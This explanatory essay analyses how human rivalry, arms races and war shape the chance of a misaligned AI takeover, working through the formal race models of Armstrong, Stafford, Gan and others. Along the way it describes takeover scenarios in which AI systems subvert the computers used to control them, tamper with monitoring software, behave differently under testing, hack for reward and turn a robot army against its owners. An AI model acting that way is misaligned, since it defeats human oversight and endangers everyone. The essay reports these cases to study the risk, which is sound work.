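# How Human Conflict Affects Misaligned AI Takeover Before and During the Attempt

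## Two points at which conflict can affect an AI takeover

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain control over humanity's future and humans cannot take it back. Most of the worry is about misaligned AI, which pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Human conflict, from competition between companies to war between great powers, can affect a takeover at two points. Before any system is capable of a takeover, conflict shapes whether, when and how people build the first ones that are. Once such a system exists, conflict may make an attempt easier or harder to defeat. People can easily confuse these two effects and mistake an argument about the second for an argument about both.

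No AI takeover has occurred. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review, uses the wider term "loss of control". ASIS, an association of security professionals, describes this as at least one AI system operating beyond anyone's control. Loss of control does not always amount to takeover, because people could still catch the system after it had done damage. According to Computer Weekly, the review judged that AI systems could not yet bring about loss of control and that there was too little evidence to say when or how this might change.

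### Misaligned AI and decisive strategic advantage

Developers can unintentionally build AI systems whose goals they would reject. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, trace this problem to the way developers train AI. In reinforcement learning, a central training method, a system receives rewards for behaviour that scores well, and these rewards stand in for what people want. Capable systems often find unintended ways to collect the reward. Trainers also mostly do not know why a system behaves as it does. Many different goals would produce the same good behaviour in training, and the difference may show only later, when the system meets situations unlike those it trained on. Testing gives limited reassurance, because frontier systems can frequently tell a test from real use and sometimes adjust their behaviour accordingly.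 As evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward, Rendall and colleagues cite the reports that OpenAI and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published in August 2026 after OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

A misaligned system could harm people as a side effect of pursuing its goals, without bearing them any ill will. More power, more resources and better odds of survival would help it achieve almost any goal. Stephen Hawking compared the people harmed to ants that drown when someone floods a valley for a hydroelectric dam. Some writers reply that a superintelligence would adopt the values of an impartial and ideally rational person. That would help only if intelligence leads to moral insight, which philosophers dispute, and the system acts on that insight. Experts are also divided. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues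 cite, 40% of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043.

A misaligned AI cannot take over without enough power. The usual term for enough power is decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to prevail over everyone else combined. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 definition, quoted in Sotala (2016), *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, requires advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that whether an agent has such an advantage depends on its situation. A technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

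*On first critical tries in AI alignment* distinguishes a unilateral advantage, where one AI agent could take over without help from others, from a coordination advantage, where a set of agents could take over together and is able to coordinate. It also covers cases in which many agents each grab for power without coordinating, over a short or long period, and humans end up with none. A coordination advantage is harder to avoid than a unilateral one because people will probably rely on some AI agents to hold others in check. For example, a country facing an AI-run military may need one of its own, and the agents on both sides together may then be stronger than the humans.

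All of these definitions concern what would happen if the AI tried to take over. Whether it tries depends on its motives, which alignment aims to get right, so a system could hold a decisive strategic advantage for years without using it.

### Fast takeoff, fast takeover and overwhelming strength

Much of the confusion on this subject comes from the word "fast". People who argue for a "slow" or a "fast" takeoff often mean quite different things, so *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* catalogues the meanings people give the term. In *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios*, Clarke and Martin (2021) said they had long been confused about how the published scenarios relate to each other.

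Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Cotton-Barratt and Ord measure its speed as the time from the first AI at a near-human level to one that far exceeds human capacities in almost all areas, or alternatively to a world in which AI does almost all economically productive work. On either measure, takeoff can end before any AI system has acted against anyone.

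A takeover is fast if it is complete before humans can organise a response. Whether a takeover counts as fast therefore depends partly on the state of human relations. Three months might be ample time for governments that already share information and have agreed what to do, but far too little for governments that suspect each other of having staged the takeover.

Overwhelming strength, or decisive strategic advantage, concerns who would win. It often accompanies speed, but either can occur without the other. Sotala argues that a hard takeoff (his term for a fast one) would be sufficient for gaining a decisive strategic advantage quickly, but is not necessary. The AI needs some offensive capability that overcomes humanity's defences. He suggests that earlier writers concentrated on hard takeoff because they could take such a capability for granted in a system vastly superior in every respect.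 In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued from historical cases that a slow takeoff could also produce this advantage, but he later added a note that the original argument contained a big mistake, so it is weak support.

A takeover can also succeed through speed without overwhelming strength, if it finishes before people organise a response. Plotters can seize a capital overnight even though the rest of the army would have crushed them given a week to organise. A system strong enough to defeat even a prepared response might instead act slowly, and people could watch it for years without being able to do anything useful.

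### Kinds of conflict

Conflict here means rivalry, arms races, political crises and war among humans. Rivalry is competition between firms or states in which each side loses if the other gets ahead. Conflict does not include the struggle between humans and AI, although Rendall and colleagues describe that struggle in similar terms, with each side tempted to strike first for fear of what the other might do.

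Competition between firms is the mildest and most familiar kind of conflict. In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, a 2023 podcast episode, Patel asked the researcher Carl Shulman how an AI takeover might happen. In part of his answer, Shulman described several private companies whose progress is within months of each other. Each can accept some risk for the chance to be first and make a large profit, or hold back and watch a competitor take much the same risk. Holding back therefore makes the world only a little safer, which is why Shulman wants governments to step in. This pressure affects people who are still building a system. Its effect is less clear once a system has begun to act against everyone, although a company might well hesitate to report an incident or switch off a profitable product.

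States race for security as well as money. Rendall and colleagues find three dangers in a race between the United States and China: a rival may win, the race may trigger a war, and humans may lose control of AI. Only the loss of control is an AI takeover, but the fear of being overtaken and the outbreak of war could both contribute to it. A race can also start from a mistaken belief that one is already under way. Rendall and colleagues consider it far from clear that China is racing towards superintelligence, and they warn that it may feel compelled to begin if the belief in a race spreads. Competition between firms and competition between states are also linked. Shulman pointed out to Patel that even if the United States and its allies regulated all the leading companies, people could still use the threat of future competition to argue for weaker safety standards.

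In a political crisis, leaders make large decisions in very little time. Taiwan is the standard example of where one could start, since it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and its disputed status already raises fears of a Sino-American conflict. AI adds a problem because governments can't count AI capability the way they count missiles, so each side may conclude that it would win. AI could also cause the crisis, if one state saw a rival's systems rapidly improving themselves and considered a preventive attack. Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that such an attack would happen. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and both leading countries have nuclear weapons.

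A war could happen before or after a dangerous AI system is created. An earlier war might wreck the data centres and chip plants that development depends on. If war came after the system existed, it would create what *On first critical tries in AI alignment* calls a period of heightened vulnerability. Seizing power might then become attractive to many AI agents at once, without any agreement between them, because attempts would be more likely to succeed.

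One kind of conflict can lead to another, but not always. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) judges that more frequent and intense smaller wars would probably raise the chance of great-power conflict as AI advances, although states can sometimes limit escalation by denying that they back a proxy. It also considers more intense arms races likely but leaves open whether they would lead to war or stable deterrence, partly because that depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage. A state may therefore race hard for years without going to war, and the race would still affect its developers.

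### Upstream and downstream effects

An upstream effect is an effect of conflict on whether, when, by whom and how people build the first takeover-capable systems, that is, systems able enough for a takeover attempt to have a serious chance. A downstream effect is an effect of conflict on the chance that a takeover attempt succeeds once such a system exists. A simple product keeps them apart:

P = B × M × T

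The probability P that misaligned AI takes over within some chosen period is the product B × M × T. B is the probability that someone builds a takeover-capable system in that period, M is the probability that this system is misaligned and able to make an attempt, and T is the probability that the attempt succeeds. Each factor is conditional on the earlier ones, so they don't need to be independent. Upstream effects of conflict change B and M, while downstream effects change T. The date of building is not a separate factor, but an earlier date can raise B because more projects finish within the period, and it can raise M by leaving less time to work on alignment.

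In the product, T covers everything that happens after the system exists, so a system that never attempts a takeover counts as a failure, whether humans switch it off before it acts or it could have tried but didn't.

The figures below are illustrative rather than measured. In the calm world, developers have time to be careful and governments cooperate fairly well. In the rivalrous world, haste makes a dangerous system somewhat more likely and misalignment much more likely, and human division makes a takeover attempt slightly more likely to succeed. In the lower two rows, B and M are unchanged, but an attempt almost always succeeds.

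| World | B | M | T | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 12% |
| Rivalrous | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 27% |
| Calm, success almost certain | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.99 | 24% |
| Rivalrous, success almost certain | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 45% |

In the first pair, rivalry adds 15 percentage points to the risk, mostly upstream. Changing only B and M, with T held at 0.5, raises the risk from 12% to 22.5%. Raising T from 0.5 to 0.6 adds the remaining 4.5 points.

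In the second pair, T is the same whether humans are united or in conflict, so there is no downstream effect. Yet the gap between the two worlds has grown from 15 points to about 21. With T equal, the gap is the difference in B × M multiplied by T, or (0.45 − 0.24) × T = 0.21 × T. If attempts succeeded only one time in ten, careless building would account for a gap of about 2 points. If they nearly always succeed, the gap is about 21 points. The better the defence, the more it makes up for careless building.

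This holds only for absolute risk. The rivalrous world is 2.25 times as dangerous as the calm one in the first pair but about 1.9 times as dangerous in the second, because the downstream part has dropped out. The absolute gap is the relevant measure for someone who cares about the probability of catastrophe.

The example also assumes the direction of every effect, and each could be the opposite. A war that destroyed chip plants might lower B. Hostile states that share no computer systems might be harder for an AI to subvert all at once, which would lower T. If rivalry lowered B × M overall, the rivalrous world would be safer upstream, and a high T would increase that benefit by the same arithmetic.

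### The interval between building and attempt

Some cases are hard to classify as upstream or downstream. Suppose a state steals the weights of a rival's best model, the numbers that store what it learned in training. If the model is not yet takeover-capable and the thief develops it further, the effect is upstream, because the theft changes who builds the first dangerous system and perhaps how carefully they build it. This case may be common, since some analysts think espionage could make any lead in AI short-lived, as Rendall and colleagues note. If the stolen model is already takeover-capable, the theft can't affect how it was built, but it can still have a downstream effect. For instance, the thief may guard the model less well, which would make a takeover attempt more likely to succeed.

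Now suppose that a takeover-capable system does something alarming, such as tampering with the software that monitors it, and the developer keeps it running because a competitor is close behind. Building is over, and the attempt has not begun. (If the warning came from an earlier, weaker model and the developer ignored it while building the successor, the effect would be upstream.)

Shulman's robot army is the hardest of these cases. In the scenario he described to Patel, AI systems have already subverted the computers that people use to control them, without those people's knowledge. The major powers distrust each other, and each fears being helpless before a rival with a vastly larger automated industry and military. A country that is a year or two ahead can hold off building machines that might one day overthrow it, but it may authorise them once others catch up. The AI systems can then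 take over by having the army disobey an order.

The ignored warning and the robot army both occur after the first takeover-capable system exists and before it makes its attempt. Both count as downstream because the dangerous system already exists and conflict changes its chance of success. In the product, they act on T. The robot army counts as downstream even though people are still building it, because it is equipment for the takeover and the AI that will use it already exists.

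Under this classification, downstream conflict can matter even when the attack leaves humans almost no time to quarrel. The takeover in Shulman's scenario is about as fast as a takeover can be, but human distrust greatly helped it months earlier by putting an army where the AI could use it. The chance of success might have been 50% when the system first existed and 99% on the day it acted, with rivalry accounting for the difference. The table sets T to 0.99 in both worlds, which assumes that the calm world would have reached the same figure. This assumption is safer when less time passes between the system's creation and its attack. If an AI becomes overwhelmingly strong within days and acts at once, conflict has almost no time to change its chance of success, but it has plenty if the AI waits two years.

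### The irrelevance claim

The irrelevance claim is that human conflict makes no difference to the outcome if takeover is fast. It fits best with the classic scenario, in which a single system becomes superintelligent in a world much like today's and wins before anyone can oppose it. Rendall and colleagues compare controlling a superintelligence that is determined to thwart us to small children controlling an adult, and it would hardly matter in that case whether the children were getting along.

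In terms of the product, this means that T is close to 1 in both the calm world and the rivalrous one. It doesn't constrain B or M. Even in the classic scenario, a race may be why somebody built the system at all, and why they took so little care over it. For conflict to be irrelevant throughout, B × M would also have to be the same in both worlds, perhaps because someone was bound to build the system and no amount of care would have aligned it. Some people do hold such views, but these concern the difficulty of alignment and the forces behind AI development, and the speed of a takeover is not obviously evidence about either.

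The claim that human conflict is irrelevant to an AI takeover may hold only once the attempt has begun. It may fail even then if the attempt lasts long enough for human rivalry to give the AI the strength that makes its victory certain.

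## How rivalry changes the care taken in building

Rivalry can make the first takeover-capable system more likely to be misaligned, because building carefully takes time and developers in a race have little of it. Rendall and colleagues assume that building general AI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely. If so, the least careful developers may well finish first. A 2020 study they cite found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, and the actors behind several of them dismissed safety concerns.

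Developers that do worry about safety must decide whether to hold back while a rival presses on, the dilemma Shulman described. Economists and political scientists have built several formal models of this choice, and the later ones still refer to a short paper from 2013.

### Capability minus safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race among n teams to build the first true AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random from 0 to μ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, while the losing teams do no harm, however low their safety levels.

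A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out values above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

The size of μ determines how much a team gains by skimping on precautions. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score. If μ is 10, that makes up for only a tenth of the range of capability. If μ is 0.5, the least capable team can overtake the most capable one if it drops all its precautions and the other keeps all of its own.

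The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. Teams could reach it without working it out in advance, by each cutting safety a little, seeing the others do the same, and cutting again.

### The equilibrium when nobody knows who is ahead

If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, all the teams are in the same position, so they choose the same safety level s and each of the n teams wins with probability 1/n. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to this state of ignorance in 2013, when organisations knew their resources but not how hard AI was or which route would lead there.

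Now let one team lower its safety by a small amount ε while the others stay at s. This has three effects:

1. The team's chance of winning rises by ε/μ. The more widely capabilities are spread, the less likely it is that a small change in score alters the order of finish.
2. Each extra win is worth se to the team. Winning has an expected payoff of s, while a rival's win has an expected payoff of s(1 − e), and the difference is se.
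3. In the cases where the team would have won anyway, which have probability 1/n, its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster. This costs the team ε/n.

In equilibrium the gain must equal the cost:

(ε/μ) × se = ε/n, so s = μ/(en)

This formula applies when μ is below en. When μ is at least en, even a fully safe team gains nothing by skimping, so s = 1. The probability of disaster is 1 − s, which is 1 − μ/(en) in the first case and zero in the second.

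With two teams, μ = 1 and the maximum enmity, e = 1, the formula gives s = 1/2, so the risk of disaster is 50%. If one team cut its safety further, from 0.50 to 0.49, its chance of winning would rise from 50% to about 51%. A win is worth 0.5 on average, because half of wins end in disaster, so the team would gain 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. But the extra danger in the races it would have won anyway lowers its expected payoff by 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005, so it has no reason to make the cut.

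If enmity falls to 0.5, then en = 1, which equals μ, and both teams choose full safety. Halving enmity cuts the risk of disaster from 50% to zero. At the old safety level, an extra win would now be worth only 0.25, so the gain from the last bit of skimping would be half the loss, and both teams would do better by becoming more careful.

In the first case, neither team gained anything from the risk. Each had an even chance of winning, as it would have if both had been perfectly safe, but its expected payoff was 0.25 instead of 0.5.

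### Enmity, the number of teams and the reward for skimping

The formula gives these risks of disaster for other values:

| Teams | Enmity | μ = 0.5 | μ = 1 | μ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 75% | 50% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 1 | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 80% | 60% | 20% |

Enmity raises the value of winning, because a team that can live with a rival's success has less to gain by overtaking it. The drop from 50% to zero is specific to the example, and the same change with five teams lowers the risk only from 80% to 60%. But less enmity never makes the race more dangerous. Enmity is also the factor that people can do most about. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between nations and groups, sharing technology, merging projects and agreeing on common aims. Sharing the winnings would also make losing more bearable. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall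 Clause* models a race in which firms can promise to do this, and finds that a promise made before anyone is clearly ahead can in theory restore full safety and leave every firm better off.

Adding teams reduces the harm each team can expect from its own carelessness. That carelessness hurts a team only when it wins, which happens half the time in a race of two and a tenth of the time in a race of ten. A small cut in safety raises its chance of winning by ε/μ however many rivals it has. With more teams, each one therefore has more reason to cut safety, because it would have lost most of the races anyway.

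A low μ makes skimping more rewarding, and as μ approaches zero the only equilibrium is for teams to take no precautions. Armstrong and colleagues think the technology largely determines μ, though funders could favour lines of research in which risk-taking gains little. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) similarly found that military technology races are usually more dangerous when small leads in performance bring larger chances of victory. In the 2013 model, the risk is also higher if teams know their own capability or everyone's.

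### Risk without a downstream stage

The game ends as soon as the winner builds its AI, so humans never get the chance to unite against a dangerous AI or to quarrel while it takes over. In terms of P = B × M × T, B is 1 because somebody always builds, and T is 1 because a disaster is final. The risk therefore equals M, which is 1 − s, where s is the winner's safety level. Even so, enmity raises the risk from zero to 50% with two teams.

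This result depends on Armstrong and colleagues' explicit assumption that a team that skimps on precautions is more likely to cause a disaster. By "disaster" they mean any AI disaster, including a takeover.

### Identical teams, a single winner and a fixed trade-off

All the teams in the 2013 model have the same enmity and prospects, but real developers differ in how much they want to win and how much danger they will accept. Polborn (2025) studied a contest in which players value the prize differently. In equilibrium they all choose the same level of dangerous activity, and whether a given level can be an equilibrium depends only on the most reckless player. Average attitudes across the industry may therefore be a poor guide to the risk, because several cautious developers will not offset a reckless one.

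The assumption of a single winner fits a world where the first system gives its owner a decisive strategic advantage. If the runner-up can still do well, losing is less bad and there is less reason to take risks. The model partly captures this, since a low e means that second place is tolerable, but it doesn't represent a winner that later loses its lead.

The 2013 model also gives every team the same fixed trade-off between safety and speed. Each unit of safety lowers a team's score by one unit, and each team chooses its safety level once. In practice, research can reduce how much precautions slow development, and a developer's leaders may become much more careful once they believe their system is dangerous. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) similarly calls the 2013 model static because its teams cannot watch each other and respond.

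### Whether competition rewards care

Much of what people call safety may involve no trade-off with competitiveness. An AI system that leaks its customers' data or deletes their files is a bad product, and its maker will lose business to more careful competitors. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) makes this point about the leading AI companies. Spending on safety is hard to separate from spending on quality, so fierce competition should lead companies to invest considerably in preventing many types of accident.

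Even where safety slows development, rivals won't necessarily abandon it. The forum post *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* begins with two players with equal resources, which each divides between safety and capabilities. Whoever puts more into capabilities wins, so each has reason to take resources away from safety. The post attributes this race to the bottom to unrealistic assumptions, drops some of them, and derives the condition under which a player benefits from moving resources from safety to capabilities. The 2013 model has a similar condition, in which a team gains by cutting safety only if the proportional rise in its chance of winning, multiplied by enmity, exceeds the proportional fall in its safety. In that model, two teams with μ = 2 remain perfectly safe however hard they compete.

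The difficulty with the objection is that customers can only reward safety they can see. Until it goes wrong, a misaligned system that passes every test is as good a product as an aligned one, so a company that spent a year ruling out misalignment would have nothing extra to sell. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* accordingly argues that companies neglect forward-looking research into catastrophic risks even where they invest heavily in preventing ordinary accidents. It also assumes that company leaders believe winning the race amounts to deciding humanity's fate. In the 2013 model, that belief could mean very high enmity.

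Developers therefore probably still face a trade-off between reducing the risk of takeover and developing AI quickly. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as an "alignment tax", the computing power and time that safety measures take away from development. How large the tax is and whether it will fall are open questions. Knowing the answers would help us judge the danger of a race more than knowing how many companies are in it.

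### Rivals who can wait

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two competing states that can wait until they understand the technology they are building, which teams in the 2013 model cannot do. Each state has a level of technical knowledge from 1 to 3 and some chance of moving up a level in every period. It can wait, deploy the most capable version it knows how to build, or, from level 2, deploy a less capable version that it understands better. The more capable version is more likely to win the contest but also more likely to cause a disaster for both sides. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and no longer risks a disaster, so waiting would solve the problem if each state could rely on the other to wait.

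A disaster lowers each state's utility by 1, and losing the race lowers it by e, the level of enmity, which is again between 0 and 1. Most factors in this model can raise or lower the risk, depending on the others. Enmity is the exception, because more of it either raises the risk or has no effect. Stafford and colleagues suggest that if the United States were developing a new weapon, Britain would be unlikely to give up safety to build it first, but Russia might.

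*Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that a close race between states can be either safer or more dangerous than one with a clear leader. If enmity is moderate, or the state behind is weak, that state doesn't gamble with safety, and the danger grows if it catches up. If enmity is high and the state behind is fairly capable, it does gamble, and the danger falls if it catches up. Stafford and colleagues compare this with runners near the end of a race. Someone far behind gives up, and someone level with the leader won't risk disqualification, but a runner a little way back may see cutting a corner as the only chance of winning. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that people in a laboratory race behaved somewhat like this.

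This makes it hard to say whether a state should try to stay ahead. Restricting a rival's supply of advanced chips might leave it too weak to compete, which would be safer by this reasoning. But it might instead leave a hostile and capable rival just far enough behind to gamble. In the model, deploying a technology too early causes disasters such as accidental nuclear war and the theft of weapons. This extends easily to AI takeover if the state deploys a takeover-capable system, but Stafford and colleagues did not design the model for that case.

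### More firms and more resources

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide limited resources between speed, which improves a firm's chance of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom" but slows the firm down. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed, and doom becomes more likely if AGI arrives. This agrees with the 2013 model, in which extra competitors also increase the danger.

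Polborn's earlier model gives the opposite result. In that model, the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and additional competitors make everyone less reckless. Since the same economist reached both results with different models, a policy of merging AI companies needs a better argument than the general claim that races with more competitors are worse.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that above a critical number of firms, companies keep racing even though they expect general AI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well compete and hope to win (UChicago Harris, 2026). A chief executive may therefore sincerely warn that AI could be disastrous while spending billions on building it. The same executive might also sincerely ask for regulation, since a rule that binds every firm would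 relieve the pressure to race.

More money for each firm always brings general AI sooner, but its effect on safety depends on how many firms are competing. With few firms, the extra money can go to safety as well as speed, but with many it makes doom more likely. Limits on computing power, a common proposal, could therefore backfire in an industry with only two or three serious competitors.

### Speed itself as the gamble

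A developer can also be careless by going fast. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) fixes each lab's safety effort at 5% of its computing power and lets the lab choose how much to spend on making its models more capable. Safety knowledge builds up each month and makes every later stage of development less dangerous, so a slower lab reaches each stage knowing more about safety. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all of them own. If there is none, one lab wins a commercial prize. Finishing earlier improves a lab's odds of winning but doesn't guarantee it, and a one-year lead multiplies its odds against a given rival by 2.5.

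Gan studies the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three racing labs get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule set the same pace for all three in their joint interest, the period would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 6%.

The racing figures are inputs to the model. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then adjusted the strength of the contest until racing labs chose to use half their computing power for capability research. The model's contribution is to show the difference in outcomes between the race and the common rule, and to explain it.

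Those reasons affect how much a delay must reduce the risk before a lab will accept it. Gan measures this risk as a cumulative hazard, which is the sum of the monthly rates of catastrophe over the whole period. Under the common rule, the labs accept another month of delay if it lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 0.0025, which compensates them for receiving their profits later. A racing lab requires a reduction of about 0.083, or 33 times as much. Later profits again account for 0.0025 of this. Another 0.005 is added because each of the three labs counts only a third of the danger that its own speed creates. The remaining 0.075 comes from the fear of losing the prize.

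How much of the gap in catastrophe risk the contest explains depends on which of two causes is removed first. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap. If each lab first has to count all the danger it adds, the contest explains only 39% of the original gap. Neither percentage is the right one, because the two causes multiply each other, so Gan also reports the average of the two, 65%. With a starting risk of 25% instead of 75%, the average falls to 44%, and the race adds about 21 percentage points of risk instead of 69.

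Gan's model is later and more complex than the 2013 model, but risk still rises with enmity. Gan has no term for enmity, but a larger prize has the same effect. In the main case, the prize is worth three times what a surviving lab keeps whether or not it wins, so losing to a rival is worth a quarter as much as winning. That corresponds to an enmity of 0.75 in the 2013 model, and the racing risk is 75%. With a smaller prize, so that losing is worth half as much as winning (an enmity of 0.5), the risk falls to 49%. With a larger prize, so that losing is worth a tenth as much (0.9), it rises to 81%.

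Total risk also rises with the number of labs in Gan's calculations, from 53% with two to 75% with three and 81% with four. If each extra lab adds its own fixed amount of danger, individual labs may slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

Rivalry is at least as important in this model when takeoff is shorter. If takeoff at ordinary racing speed lasts 9 months and the market rewards a head start as before, the labs race harder, putting 95% of their computing power into capability research. The chance of catastrophe is then 77%, against about 10% under the common rule. All of this danger arises during development, and the model includes no way for anyone to fight back.

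### Safety gains that rivals spend on speed

Better safety techniques usually make a race less dangerous, but rivals can cancel part of the benefit by taking more risks. Stafford and colleagues give an example with fairly low enmity (0.3), in which one state leads the other. If deploying the most capable version carries a risk of disaster above about 20%, neither state deploys it at any point before mastering the technology. If engineers bring that risk down to just under 17%, both states deploy it at every opportunity, and the overall risk of disaster rises. Further improvements lower the overall risk, because the states are already deploying the most dangerous version and can't respond by taking a bigger gamble. With higher enmity, states reach this point after smaller safety improvements, because bitter rivals are more willing to gamble.

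The labs in Gan's model respond in a similar way, though less perversely. Raising every lab's safety effort from 5% to 25% of its computing power lowers the racing risk from 75% to about 54%, even though the labs put as much of the remainder as they can into capability research. The same effort under a common rule would lower the risk to about 4%. Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on controls and audits that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord sets no limit on speed, so in the model it can reduce the danger but does not change the race.

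One lab's restraint helps only somewhat. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that rivals should slow down if a company can make a credible commitment to caution. In Gan's model, when one of three labs slows to the pace of the common rule, the others cut their research share from 50% to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, a reduction about a quarter as large as the rule would achieve if it bound all three. A voluntary pledge by all three would not last, because each lab would gain by speeding up again.

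All of this assumes that developers learn about safety by waiting. Gan finds that if safety knowledge did not grow with time, delay would only prolong exposure to dangerous systems, so neither racing labs nor labs under the common rule would slow down.

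## How rivalry changes secrecy and outside scrutiny

Rivalry encourages AI developers to hide their systems' capabilities from rivals, and to hide information about safety from people who might find faults, such as outside researchers, regulators and the developers' own staff. A company that announces a new capability shows competitors what is possible and perhaps how to copy it. If it announces a safety problem, customers may leave, and a government may halt its work while its competitors carry on.

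In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), Kokotajlo predicts that the leaders of the first AGI project will conceal it for months because they will fear that the public will turn on them, that competitors will race harder and that someone will shut them down. He guessed at the time that companies usually announced a capability three to nine months after it first appeared internally.

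Competition can also lead companies to share more information, since they need customers and investors. But they advertise their capabilities and have far less reason to publicise faults, so rivalry probably leads them to hide faults more reliably than strengths.

Secrecy about a developer's progress and secrecy about a system's faults can have opposite effects on safety. Developers change how much risk they take based on what they know about their rivals' progress, and outsiders' knowledge of a system's faults affects whether anyone corrects them before it is too late.

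### What teams know about each other's capability

The equilibrium described earlier for the 2013 race model assumed that no team knew how capable any team was, including itself. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for private information, where each team knows only its own capability, and for public information, where every team knows everyone's. With two teams, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

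| Enmity | μ | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Ignorance is safest in every row. Public information is dangerous because it can reveal that a rival is close. Suppose one team leads by a gap Δ in capability and chooses safety level s. The runner-up can overtake it by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ. Winning in this way is worth about s − Δ to the runner-up, and losing is worth s(1 − e). It has no reason to overtake if s(1 − e) is at least s − Δ, which is the same as saying that s is at most Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses

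s = Δ/e

or full safety if the gap is at least as large as the enmity. At enmity 1, a leader with a gap of 0.6 chooses a safety level of 0.6. With a gap of 0.2 it chooses 0.2, which means an 80% risk of disaster. The leader would like to be more careful, but then its rival could profitably overtake it.

Teams that don't know how their capabilities compare have less reason to skimp on safety, because a small cut will probably not change the result. When μ is 2 and enmity is at its maximum, learning each other's capabilities raises the risk from zero to 42%.

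With private information, the danger comes from weak teams. In a race between two teams, a team with capability x chooses a safety level of x/(1 + e), up to a maximum of 1. A weak team will probably lose, so it risks little by cutting safety to improve its chance of winning. The more capable team still wins in equilibrium, so the winner is very careless only when both teams are weak.

Under these formulas, neither public nor private information is always safer, because the leader's safety level responds differently to enmity in each case. Halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 doubles the safety level when information is public, unless it reaches the maximum first, but raises it by at most a third when information is private. When μ = 1, the risk is the same in both cases at enmity 1, but at enmity 0.5 it is 42% with public information and 56% with private.

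Raising μ makes private information safer relative to public information. It spreads out the teams' capabilities, and the chance that both teams are weak falls faster than the chance that they are close in capability. For large μ, the risk falls roughly as 1/μ² with private information and as 1/μ with public information. At enmity 0.5, private information becomes safer than public information once μ exceeds about 1.7.

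More teams usually mean more danger, but they can also reduce it. With private information, enmity 0.5 and μ = 5, the risk is 3% with two teams but about 1.3% with five, because five teams are less likely to all be weak at once.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to share information when enmity and μ are low, and to keep it secret when either is higher. They add that secrecy can undermine the trust teams need to reach an agreement. Developers constantly test their own systems, so complete ignorance is hardly an option any more. The remaining options are private and public information, and choosing between them with the model requires values for enmity and μ, which nobody has measured.

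### Hidden capability and mutual restraint

Teams in the 2013 model can't respond to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can adjust their speed at every moment. Safety research advances at a steady rate, slower than the firms' top speed. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's. The firms are racing if both go at top speed and pacing if both keep level with safety research.

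The threat of a race can hold both firms to a safe pace, with each ready to switch to top speed if it sees the other cheat. Secrecy weakens this threat. If a firm's capabilities stay hidden until it deploys them, it can race unnoticed for the whole of a fixed lag between development and deployment. Suppose that lag is six months and safety research limits the safe pace to half the top speed. A firm that cheats then gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival notices, and it keeps that lead after the rival starts racing too.

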